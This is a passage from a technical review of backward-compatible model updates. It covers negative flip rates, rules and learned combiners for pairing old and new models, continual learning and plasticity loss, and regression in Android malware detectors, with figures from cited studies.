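Both models are perfectly calibrated. The new one is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, because its underconfidence on easy inputs cancels its overconfidence on hard ones. But the rule picks the worse model on the easy half of the inputs, which lowers accuracy by five points.

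Real networks aren't perfectly calibrated, so Adam and colleagues tested whether better calibration would help. They applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one constant chosen to bring confidence closer to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it greatly reduced both models' calibration error, but the rule's accuracy fell from 84.17% to 84.08% and its NFR rose from 2.17% to 2.19%. Both models had been overconfident, so scaling lowered the confidence of both and changed which was more confident on only 324 of the 10,000 test images. The rule's new choice was better on 20 of these, worse on 29 and no different on the rest.

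This test doesn't show that calibration is irrelevant, because a single constant can't correct a model that is underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others, which is the problem in the table above. Even ideal confidence would leave some negative flips, since a model with 50% confidence is almost as likely to be right as one with 51%. The combined rule prevents some of these flips by using the old model's prediction even when the new model is slightly more confident.

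### Learning how to combine the models

Another option is to train a small model, called a learned combiner, to predict the class from the old and new models' outputs. Adam and colleagues trained it on the validation set and found that plain logistic regression usually worked best. The combiner can be right where both models are wrong, but it can also add negative flips by being wrong where both are right. The distilled combiner, a small neural network, uses ordinary distillation toward the old model to counter these flips.

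Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, train the combination together with the new model. A small network called a gate reads the new model's internal features and sets α, the weight on the old model, separately for each input:

combined logits = α × old logits ÷ T + (1 − α) × new logits

The constant T scales the old logits. The new model trains alone until the last epoch. If the gate trained with it from the start, the gate would quickly learn to rely on the old model, which is already trained.

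They tested the method on three text tasks, replacing one pretrained language model with a larger or newer one. It removed 62% of the negative flips on average, with accuracy about equal to the new model's. A plain average of the two models, without a gate, gave much of that benefit. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a paragraph answers a question, updating from BERT-base to BERT-large gave an NFR of 2.72% with the new model alone, 1.04% with the plain average and 0.73% with the gate. The gate's lead is less certain on the smallest task, where the test set had only about 400 examples and the gate's NFR of 1.18% amounts to about five negative flips.

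Lai and colleagues also suggest a way to retire the old model. The team stores the old model's logits for inputs it has already seen. For any other input, the system uses the logits of the most similar stored input. This suits services that receive many repeated requests.

When models output a whole structure, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence, the old model can be used to choose among the new model's predictions. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) had the new model generate ten candidates and served the one that the old model rated most probable. For a parser of virtual-assistant requests, this lowered the NFR from 3.16% to 0.69% and raised accuracy from 87.0% to 87.5%. An ensemble of five new models lowered the NFR only to 2.70%. The method works better when the candidates are varied. Generating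 them with randomly chosen neurons switched off gave the 0.69%, while taking them from a standard search for the highest-scoring outputs gave 1.63%.

### The comparison on 13 datasets

Adam and colleagues compared their methods with distillation and ensembles on the same 13 datasets used to test warm starts. They again reported an NFR only where a method was at least as accurate as a cold start. Each test covered a single update, with new data from the same distribution as the old.

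The table shows the results for STL-10, a small collection of photographs. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, compare each method with the cold start. They omit the ensembles, which have a different old model.

| | NFR | Accuracy | Negative flips prevented | Positive flips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 12.4% | 62.4% | – | – |
| Distillation | 6.6% | 64.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
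| Ensembles | 5.2% | 71.9% | – | – |
| Confidence rule | 5.0% | 67.2% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Combined rule | 4.4% | 66.6% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Learned combiner | 6.4% | 68.5% | 5.9% | none (0.2% gained) |
| Distilled combiner | 2.2% | 63.3% | 10.2% | 9.2% |

The combined rule had a lower NFR than distillation and ensembles on all 13 datasets. The distilled combiner had the lowest NFR of any method on seven of them, but it was less accurate than the cold-start model on CIFAR-100.

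The ensemble's NFR isn't directly comparable with that of the other methods. They start from a single deployed network, while the ensemble's NFR counts flips from an old ensemble, which is more accurate and so has more correct predictions that could flip. But the new ensemble also makes fewer errors, which limits the number of negative flips it can have. One way to adjust for this is to divide the NFR by the new version's error rate, a ratio Cai and colleagues call negative flip impact. On STL-10, negative flips made up 18% of the ensemble's errors and 13% of the combined rule's, so the combined rule still does better on this measure.

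Larger ensembles narrow the gap. On the face dataset FairFace, ensembles of nine or more networks matched the combined rule's NFR of 5.1%, and only the distilled combiner had a clearly lower rate, at 2.6%. The trained combiners also had the advantage of learning from the validation labels, which the other methods used only to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. STL-10 had 1,000 validation examples, compared with 4,000 training images.

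### Does this bypass the tradeoff?

Adam and colleagues say that their method bypasses the tradeoff between stability and plasticity, because the new model learns freely and the old one supplies the stability. But users receive the combined predictions, so they don't benefit from what the new model has learned on inputs where the rule overrides it. If the combination is only as accurate as the new model, it loses one positive flip for every negative flip it prevents. To prevent more negative flips than it loses positive ones, it must be more accurate than the new model.

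The confidence rule did achieve such a gain on STL-10, where it was 4.8 points more accurate than the new model alone. Both networks had learned from only a few thousand images, so each was probably right about many that the other got wrong. Elsewhere the gain was smaller:

| | Distillation: prevented / lost | Combined rule: prevented / lost | Distilled combiner: prevented / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
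| CIFAR-10 | 2.1% / 1.1% | 4.4% / 2.9% | 5.8% / 5.7% |
| FairFace | 5.2% / 4.8% | 7.4% / 6.8% | 9.8% / 9.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1.4% / 1.3% | 4.2% / 4.1% | 4.4% / 4.2% |

With STL-10 included, distillation lost between 0.5 and 0.9 positive flips for each negative flip it prevented, and the combined rule's ratio was similar, between 0.5 and 1.0. The combined rule prevented more negative flips than distillation and still matched cold-start accuracy. The distilled combiner prevented the most negative flips, but it lost almost one positive flip for each, so it was barely more accurate than the new model alone.

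Serving two models also doubles the computation for each input. Adam and colleagues say their method uses about one-seventh of the computation of an ensemble of seven. That is right for training, since they train one new network instead of seven, but serving still requires running two networks, so it uses two-sevenths of the ensemble's computation. The extra computation may matter little to a company that already runs both versions to compare them before a launch.

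A further problem appears at the second update. Adam and colleagues tested only one update, and they describe a system that runs the current model and the one before it. By then, users are used to the combination's answers rather than those of either model. Suppose the input is a photograph of a wolf:

| | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Wolf | 80% |
| Second model | Dog | 70% |
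| Third model | Wolf | 60% |

After the first update, the confidence rule serves the first model's correct answer, "wolf". After the second update, it chooses between the second and third models and serves the second model's answer, "dog". Users see a new mistake, although the third model was right. The guarantee against added negative flips fails here because it covers only flips from the second model's predictions, not flips from the answers users saw.

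To restore the guarantee, a team would have to treat the whole combination as the old model, so it would be running six models after five updates. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed number of recent models and combining their scores, which limits how many models must run but gives up the guarantee for older answers. They also suggest distilling the old models into a smaller one, but distillation copies them imperfectly, the problem that choosing between predictions was meant to avoid.

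### Updating stored predictions

Keeping an old model in use takes fewer resources when the inputs don't change. A photo service, for example, may store a label for every picture in a user's collection and revise the labels when a better model appears. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, where nobody has labelled the pictures by hand and running each new model on all of them may be too expensive.

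Their method stores a probability for every possible label of each picture, starting with equal probabilities. When a model makes a prediction, Bayes' rule updates them:

new probability of label k ∝ old probability of k × chance that this model gives this prediction when k is correct

The second factor comes from the model's record on labelled data. Suppose there are three classes, and the first model is right 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two classes. It predicts "dog". A second model, right 80% of the time, then predicts "wolf", and a third, right 85% of the time, also predicts "wolf".

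| | Dog | Fox | Wolf | Wolf ÷ dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first model | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.2 |
| After the second model | 34% | 7% | 59% | 1.7 |
| After the third model | 5% | 1% | 94% | 19.4 |

The simplest rule always stores the most probable label, so it would switch to "wolf" after the second model. If a new mistake is c times as bad as a correction is good, the cost-ratio rule switches only when the new label is more than c times as probable as the stored one. With c = 2 or c = 10, it would switch after the third model.

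If the team can re-evaluate only some pictures, it chooses the least certain ones, those with the highest entropy. Pictures that are ambiguous to everyone, such as one of a vegetable that could be a cucumber or a zucchini, may therefore be chosen again and again, using up the limited number of re-evaluations.

Träuble and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with a sequence of 17 published networks, which makes 16 updates. The table shows the results when every photograph is re-evaluated at each update.

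| Rule | Final accuracy | Negative flips over all updates |
|---|---|---|
| Always store the newest prediction | 79.2% | 24,214 |
| Majority vote of all models so far | 78.9% | 7,352 |
| Most probable label | 77.1% | 4,378 |
| Cost ratio, c = 2 | 77.1% | 3,368 |
| Cost ratio, c = 10 | 77.0% | 2,112 |

The strictest rule removed 91% of the negative flips and lowered final accuracy by 2.2 points. Positive flips also fell, from about 29,900 to 7,200 as calculated from these figures. Losing many of those probably did no harm, since a picture whose label flips back and forth produces a positive flip each time the label becomes correct again. A plain majority vote removed 70% of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

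The method assumes that the models err independently, given the correct label. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to share mistakes, so the rule treats repeated evidence as new and can give too much probability to an old error. Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, and attribute some lost accuracy on ImageNet to errors in the estimated probabilities. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were all between about 93% and 95% accurate, their rules ended up more accurate than always storing the newest prediction.

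Re-evaluating only a tenth of the pictures at each update gave 75.2% accuracy and 515 negative flips with c = 10. The same budget was much less effective on ObjectNet, whose photographs differ from those the networks had trained on. The strictest rule reached 17.2% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for storing the newest prediction. A strict rule needs matching predictions from several models before it changes a label, and with few re-evaluations it may never get them.

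Zhao and colleagues included an adapted version of this method in their comparison of ways to replace a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50. It did badly, with an NFR of 4.56%, compared with 4.30% for an untreated update, and an error rate that rose from 24.66% to 26.51%. This result is weak evidence about the original method, which revises stored labels and had up to 17 predictions per picture to draw on. Zhao and colleagues instead used the cost-ratio rule to produce training targets for a single new network, which then had to classify unseen images without the old model. Their stronger objection is practical. For live inputs, the original method would need several models running at once, which they consider prohibitive.

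### Routing between versions

Running the old model only where the new one is likely to fail would save much of the cost. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this with successive versions of openly available language models. Sheng and Lu ranked requests by the estimated risk of a negative flip and sent the riskiest 10% to the old version. Sending a random 10% would repair about 10% of the negative flips.

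| Update and task | Repaired using the new model's confidence | Repaired using a comparison of both models | Accuracy change with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Neither signal was consistently better. The only clear gain in accuracy was about three of 164 programming problems, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results. The comparison also requires running both models on a request before deciding where to send it, so it saves no computation.

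Their other measurements help explain why routing is hard. On a multiple-choice test, they measured how often the new model was less confident on a random negative flip than on a random other question. Among questions the old model had got right, this happened 82% to 85% of the time. Among all questions, it happened only 59% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Low confidence is a sign that the new model may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the old model is right, and a live system doesn't know which questions the old model can answer.

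A team can also make the choice once for the whole model. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, keep the old model unless tests show that, on every important group of inputs, the new one is worse by no more than a set tolerance. They contrast this with the weaker practice of releasing an update when tests detect no harm. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of which had fallen just beyond the tolerance, the weaker practice released the harmful update in 99.7% of trials and the stricter one in 2.6%. The weaker standard is easier to pass when tests are noisy, because noise makes harm harder to detect.

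The stricter standard can block learning altogether. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on real images of digits, applying it meant keeping the old model every time, even when further training had raised average accuracy, because there was too little test data to certify the update. With their general-purpose bound and a tolerance of one percentage point, certifying an update for a group on which both models scored equally would take about 60,000 labelled examples from that group. A test that accounted for how rarely the two models disagree could use fewer examples, so an update with less churn would also be easier to certify.

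## The stability-plasticity dilemma in continual learning

Continual learning studies models that learn from a sequence of tasks, or from data that changes over time. Researchers faced the tension between stability and plasticity there decades before anyone counted negative flips, and several of the update methods above closely resemble continual learning methods. Their usual problem differs from a classifier update, though, because their models can rarely reuse the old training data.

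### Adaptive resonance

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described the dilemma while designing a network that sorts inputs into categories without labels. Such a network must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events, but stable enough that irrelevant or often repeated events do not gradually degrade what it has learned.

Their design stores a prototype for each category and handles an input in four steps:

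1. The input activates the category that seems to fit it best.
2. The network compares the input with that category's prototype.
3. If the two match closely enough, the network refines the prototype.
4. If they don't, a second subsystem resets the first, and the search continues until the input finds a matching category or starts a new one.

An unfamiliar input therefore doesn't overwrite a familiar category. Carpenter and Grossberg argue that the first subsystem alone would either be too rigid to form new categories or keep recoding the old ones. A setting called vigilance determines how closely an input must match a category to join it. If the network required 90% agreement, two patterns that agree on two of three features would go into separate categories, but two that agree on 30 of 31 could share one.

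Another option is to keep the old model in service alongside the new one. New learning can't damage the old model, but the system has to determine which of the two suits each input.

In 1986, stability meant resisting irrelevant experience. Grossberg's later summary, *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), emphasises fast learning that doesn't erase earlier memories, which is closer to what continual learning researchers now mean by stability.

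### Catastrophic forgetting

The best-known early evidence that ordinary networks lack this stability came from McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the early research, recounts that they taught a network to add one to other numbers and then trained it on sums that add two, after which it forgot the first set. When they imitated a classic experiment on human memory for word lists, the network again forgot abruptly rather than gradually. Ratcliff found the same problem in networks of other sizes and types.

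A network forgets because it stores everything it learns in the same weights. While it trains on the second set of sums, the loss measures errors only on those sums, so a training step can ruin its answers to the first set. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) contrasts this with people, who can learn new skills without compromising old ones.

Training on both sets together avoids the problem, because errors on the old sums then count too. A team that retrains its classifier on all its data does this. Continual learning researchers usually rule it out, either because storing the old data is impractical or because they want to imitate human learning.

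### Protecting the weights that mattered

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the missing data with a penalty on changes to the weights:

loss = L + (λ ÷ 2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

L is the loss on the new task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which estimates how important weight i is to the old model, as in the weighted form of interpolation. The penalty keeps weights with a large Fᵢ near their old values and lets weights with Fᵢ = 0 move freely.

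The two methods are more alike than they look. Suppose that L is a simple bowl, equal to half the squared distance from the weights that suit the new task best. Setting the gradient of the full loss to zero gives:

final weight = (best new weight + λ × F × old weight) ÷ (1 + λ × F)

With λ = α ÷ (1 − α), this is the formula for weighted interpolation.

Real losses are not such simple bowls, and a penalty during training lets other weights adjust to compensate, which averaging afterwards can't do. In continual learning, the penalty may be the only thing that preserves the old task. In a classifier update, L already includes the old examples, so the penalty mainly favours accurate solutions that change fewer predictions.

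### Matching the old network's outputs

Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2016, constrains the outputs instead of the weights. Before training, the team runs the old network on the new task's images and records its outputs for the old classes. It then adds output units for the new classes and trains on two terms:

loss = (error on the new task) + λ × (distance from the recorded outputs)

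Suppose a network that distinguishes dogs from wolves must also learn to distinguish cars from trucks. Given an image of a truck, the old network might output 60% dog and 40% wolf. Although this output is useless as a classification, training the updated network to reproduce it discourages changes to features that the network also needs for dogs. This protection depends on the new images activating those features, so it may fail if they have little in common with the old images.

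Distillation in a classifier update also trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, but it can use the old training data as well as the new, so the constraint covers the kinds of input that users already send. However, the labels and the old outputs concern the same classes, so they conflict directly wherever the old model is wrong. In Learning without Forgetting, the label loss and the distillation loss apply to separate output units and conflict only through the weights they share.

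### Forgetting on average and input by input

Schumann and colleagues place data updates within continual learning. They note that, unlike in the usual settings, the old data remains available and they measure interference by negative flips rather than lost accuracy.

| | Usual continual learning | Usual classifier update |
|---|---|---|
| Old training data | Little or none | All of it |
| What is new | A task, some classes or a different kind of data | More examples, sometimes new classes |
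| Measure of stability | Average accuracy kept on earlier tasks | Agreement with the old model on each input |

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a model. In the following example, both versions classify seven of ten inputs correctly:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
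| New model | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Accuracy stays at 70%, so average forgetting is zero. But the new model gets inputs 1 to 3 wrong, out of the seven that the old model got right. These three negative flips give a negative flip rate (NFR) of 30%. Average forgetting measures the change in accuracy, so corrections on some inputs can offset new mistakes on others, as they did in Yan and colleagues' two ResNet-18 runs. Average forgetting is still a useful warning, because the NFR is always at least as large as the fall in accuracy.

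*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) argues that most continual learning methods try to approximate a model trained on all the tasks together. A classifier team can train that model directly, so the team's negative flips would remain even if continual learning achieved its usual goal.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it with thousands of small tasks, each of which required a network to distinguish two ImageNet classes after training on 1,200 images. The tasks were equally hard on average, so falling accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88% of test images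 correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear model, whatever the step size.

Another of their experiments resembles a series of classifier updates. They trained an 18-layer network on five CIFAR-100 classes, then added five more classes at a time until it had all 100. The old images stayed in the training set, and each of the 20 rounds lasted 200 epochs. At every stage, they compared this network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. The network that continued from its old weights was more accurate at first, but its advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

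This happened despite data augmentation, a penalty on large weights and a learning rate reset to its starting value each round. The network classified early classes at least as accurately as later ones, so it hadn't simply forgotten the first classes.

As training went on, many neurons became inactive and others became redundant. Shrink and perturb reduced the loss of accuracy. A method called continual backpropagation removed it by occasionally replacing the neurons that contributed least. It tracks each neuron's usefulness with a running average:

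usefulness = 0.99 × previous usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A replacement neuron starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on predictions until training changes its outgoing weights. The neuron it replaces was contributing little. In the CIFAR-100 network's last hidden layer, the method replaced a neuron about once every 200 training steps. It should disturb existing predictions less than adding noise to every weight does, but Dohare and colleagues didn't measure churn.

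### What causes it, and when it starts

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, describe plasticity loss as getting trapped in regions of weight space that gradient descent can't leave. For example, two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so ordinary training never separates them. They find that the compression that helps a network generalise on fixed data also steers it toward these traps. This would explain why remedies that inject randomness work.

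Loss of plasticity is harder to detect from a network's internal state. One popular indicator is the rank of the network's features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) constructed a network with nearly the highest possible rank that couldn't learn a particular task at all, because the labels depended only on the directions its features lacked. A sufficiently wide random network could remove almost all of the error on the same task in one step. They propose instead measuring the strength and consistency of the gradients on labelled examples from the new task. In two standard tests, this measure was more reliable at ranking networks by their ability to learn than measures that ignore the labels.

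Larger models seem to lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per turn. After each full rotation, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, at some point began to learn it less efficiently. They fitted the onset with a formula:

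number of turns before decline = 0.000013 × parameters^0.8269

Doubling the number of parameters delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates beyond the largest model tested. The effect was small enough for differences between the languages to obscure it.

Experimental results are somewhat mixed on whether plasticity loss requires the data to change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) replaced the usual abrupt switches between tasks with gradual transitions, and plasticity loss became much milder. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models, with up to 27 million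 parameters excluding word embeddings, on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and all three still eventually declined. A steady supply of similar data probably only delays the problem.

### Warm starts at every update

The CIFAR-100 experiment suggests that a single comparison can mislead a team that warm-starts every update. One warm start may reduce accuracy little or not at all, and the first few may even improve it, but the losses build up over later rounds. Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Their 20 rounds also involved 4,000 epochs of training and a twentyfold increase in classes, so a classifier that receives a little similar data each month may keep its ability to learn for much longer.

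A team can check for lost accuracy by training a cold-started model on the same data every few updates and comparing its accuracy with that of the warm-started one. If the gap is too large, the team can deploy the cold-started model, but this gives up the stability that warm starts provided and may cause many negative flips in one release. Distilling the cold-started model toward the one in service would limit these flips. Continual backpropagation might avoid the need for a restart, although nobody in these studies measured its effect on negative flips.

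Losing plasticity doesn't make a model stable. Even when many of a network's neurons are inactive, its predictions can still change whenever training updates the remaining weights. A long chain of warm starts could therefore reduce both stability and plasticity.

### When the past misleads

All of this assumes that old data is still correct. Liu and Mou mention the word "sick", which can now mean "cool" as well as "ill". A film-review classifier trained on older reviews might read "a sick film" as negative, and keeping that answer would preserve a mistake. The test set has to be updated too, because if it still has the old label, a correct adaptation counts as a negative flip.

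Recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next, face this problem constantly. In *Embracing Plasticity*, Yoo, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared retraining a model on all the data with fine-tuning the old model on only the new data, at each of five successive stages. Fine-tuning did better when the records were in chronological order. When they shuffled the records in two Amazon datasets so that old and new data were alike, retraining did better.

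The table shows the share of a user's later choices that appeared among the top ten recommendations. The datasets cover purchases of CDs and video games on Amazon and visits to places on Gowalla, a social network.

| | CDs | Video games | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data | 0.71% | 0.88% | 2.15% |
| Fine-tuning on new data | 0.86% | 1.38% | 2.69% |
| Fine-tuning, held near the old model (GraphSAIL) | 0.77% | 1.26% | 1.98% |
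| Fine-tuning, held by a different amount for each user (LWC-KD-PIW) | 0.95% | 1.42% | 2.88% |
| Fine-tuning, with extra plasticity for changing users | 0.92% | 1.61% | 2.91% |

GraphSAIL, which ties the new model to several kinds of information in the old one, did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three datasets. Adjusting the tie for each user worked better. The last row shows Yoo and colleagues' own approach, which first fine-tunes one model freely, then trains another from the old weights and pulls it toward the first for users whose tastes have changed. Their full method also pulls it toward the old model for users whose tastes are stable, which raised the result for CDs to 1.03% but slightly lowered the result for video games, to 1.57%.

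Fine-tuning helped users with changing tastes more than users with stable tastes. For CDs, the gains were 0.36 and 0.10 points, though the gain for stable users was within the margin of error. A classifier team could similarly use a smaller α for groups of inputs whose correct answers are changing. However, Yoo and colleagues measured ranking and didn't count how many good recommendations each update lost.

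Lanzillotta and colleagues asked more generally when old data helps. They compared a model that trains on all the data so far with one that starts again on each task's data alone, giving both the same number of training steps. On photographs of ten classes whose appearance changed slowly between 2004 and 2014, average accuracy during learning was 68.1% with the old data and 46.5% without it. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, average accuracy was 43.0% with the old data and 47.0% without it.

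Old data gives the model a head start, but if it conflicts with the current task, it also causes a lasting error. The head start matters less the longer a task lasts, so there is a break-even point:

critical duration = (total extra error from starting again) ÷ (lasting error per step from old data)

If starting again adds 300 units of error in total and the old data adds 0.05 units per step, the model that starts again has the lower total error after 6,000 steps. If the old data causes no lasting error, that model's total error stays higher. On the slowly changing photographs, quadrupling the length of each task reduced old data's advantage from 21.6 to 10 points.

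A compromise is to train only on a window of recent tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues derived the best window for a simple model whose ideal weights wander at random:

| Training steps per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best window, in tasks | 173 | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Keeping what the model learned from every task is best in the long run if the ideal weights stay within a fixed region, but if they move steadily in one direction, only what it learned from the current task is worth keeping.

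These rules judge a model only by its performance on current data, and Lanzillotta and colleagues say that training on all tasks remains the right standard where memory matters for other reasons. Backward compatibility is one such reason, because dropping old examples may raise accuracy on this month's inputs while breaking an older kind of request that a few customers still send. A team can drop old data from training but keep a correctly labelled sample of it for counting negative flips.

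### How far the analogy goes

The dilemma implies that a model must give up some learning to become more stable. That is true of the hundred indistinguishable photographs described earlier, where labeling the 40 dogs correctly means mislabeling the 60 wolves. It isn't true of two networks that differ only in their random initial weights. Neither has anything new to learn, and replacing each with an average of several networks removes most of their disagreements and usually raises accuracy, so the obstacle is the extra computation.

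Carpenter and Grossberg's original wording fits this case better than the modern emphasis on old and new tasks. A different random seed is an irrelevant event, and a stable system wouldn't change its answers because of it. A team can estimate how much of its problem comes from such events by training the new model twice on the same data with different seeds. Negative flips between the two runs aren't caused by new information, so preventing them need not reduce what the model learns.

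## Malware detectors and clinical models

In some applications, a single negative flip can do serious harm. A phone may install malware that its security software used to block, or a doctor may overlook a patient whom the old model would have flagged. Researchers have tested updates in both fields but measure stability differently in each.

### Malware that a detector stops catching

When an updated malware detector misses a sample that the previous version caught, users lose protection they already had, which does not happen when it misses a new kind of malware. Old samples remain dangerous on Android phones because a few malware families stay active for years and attackers reuse or slightly modify existing samples. Antivirus programs recognise exact copies by their signatures, which keep working when the classifier changes. But a small modification can defeat a signature, so protection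 against variants depends on the classifier.

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) use "security regression" for malware that a detector catches before an update and misses afterwards. They measure it as the negative flip rate (NFR) on malware, comparing each version with the previous one. The backward rate covers apps from past and current periods, and the forward rate covers those from current and future periods. Both seem to count flips as a share of all malware in the test set. If the old version caught 84% of that malware, an NFR of 3.4% means the new version misses about 4% of what the old one caught.

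Detectors receive too much data for full retraining to be practical at every update. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus software, records about 450,000 new malware samples a day. Ghiani and colleagues therefore tested five continual learning methods, which aim to limit catastrophic forgetting. Two were elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting. The other three work as follows:

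- Replay mixes a small store of old examples, here 200, into the new training data.
- A-GEM uses a store of the same size to steer training steps away from interfering with earlier learning.
- Synaptic intelligence penalises changes to important weights, as elastic weight consolidation does.

They then added focal distillation to each method, with a weight of 1 on every training example and an extra 0.5 where the old model was right.

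The main tests used two datasets, divided into three-month batches. ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware, and TESSERACT has about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. Both leave out apps that only a few antivirus scanners flagged. These apps are probably among the hardest to classify, so flip rates could be higher in deployment.

The table gives the share of malware detected and then the NFR on malware, both in backward mode. The detector was a small neural network.

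| | ELSA | TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | 87.1% / 1.16% | 92.3% / 0.54% |
| Fine-tuning on the newest batch | 84.0% / 3.17% | 84.9% / 2.92% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 83.9% / 3.38% | 84.9% / 2.93% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 83.9% / 3.40% | 85.0% / 2.92% |
| A-GEM | 83.5% / 3.46% | 85.1% / 2.83% |
| Replay | 83.2% / 2.76% | 85.7% / 2.28% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 84.5% / 1.48% | 84.6% / 1.87% |
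| Learning without Forgetting, with replay | 83.5% / 1.29% | 84.9% / 1.51% |
| Fine-tuning, with focal distillation | 83.7% / 1.05% | 81.3% / 1.75% |
| A-GEM, with focal distillation | 82.0% / 1.76% | 78.0% / 2.51% |

The two methods that protect important weights prevented no more flips than plain fine-tuning. Adding focal distillation to fine-tuning removed 67% of the flips on ELSA and lowered detection by 0.3 points. On TESSERACT, it removed 40% of the flips and lowered detection by 3.6 points. It also reduced false alarms on both datasets.

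Learning without Forgetting may be the better choice, although Ghiani and colleagues emphasise focal distillation. Combined with replay, Learning without Forgetting roughly halved the flips on TESSERACT and left detection unchanged. One likely reason is that it matches probabilities at a temperature of 1, which allows more corrections than matching logits does.

The difference is larger in forward mode, where the test includes malware from later periods. On TESSERACT, fine-tuning detected 70.8% of malware with an NFR of 2.09%. Adding focal distillation lowered the NFR to 0.76%, but it also lowered detection to 61.9%. Learning without Forgetting with replay detected 71.6% with an NFR of 1.08%. The detection rates have standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one method detects more malware than another.

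A team can compare these losses by deciding how much worse it is to miss a known sample than a new one. In the forward test, focal distillation prevented 1.3 flips per hundred malware samples at each update, but the detector missed 8.9 more samples per hundred overall. Leaving aside the benefit of fewer false alarms, the tradeoff is worthwhile only if the extra harm of missing a known sample is nearly seven times the harm of an ordinary miss. In backward mode, the extra harm would have to be about three times that of an ordinary miss for TESSERACT and 0.15 times for ELSA.

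Other detectors started with more flips. A linear support vector machine with synaptic intelligence had an NFR of 6.44% on ELSA, and focal distillation lowered it to 1.87% while improving the balance between missed malware and false alarms. For a deeper network that reads an app's instruction codes, focal distillation lowered the NFR from 7.08% to 3.35%, but it also cut detection from 76.3% to 63.9%. Training the same network on all the data gave an NFR of 2.91% and detected 85.2% of malware, so old data was far more useful than the distillation penalty.

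Ghiani and colleagues also tested classifiers that identify malware families, adding ten families at a time until there were 100. Focal distillation raised the average accuracy of synaptic intelligence with replay from 72.5% to 78.1% and lowered its NFR from 9.8% to 7.4%. Accuracy probably improved along with stability because the penalty also reduced forgetting. The average drop in accuracy on earlier families shrank from 30.0 to 22.2 points. Retraining on all the data did much better, with 90.8% accuracy and an NFR of 1.5%.

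### Updates that weaken resistance to attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is robust on an image if no alteration within a set limit changes its correct answer. Suppose the limit is 8 units, and the table shows the smallest alteration that fools each model:

| Image | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
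| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 |

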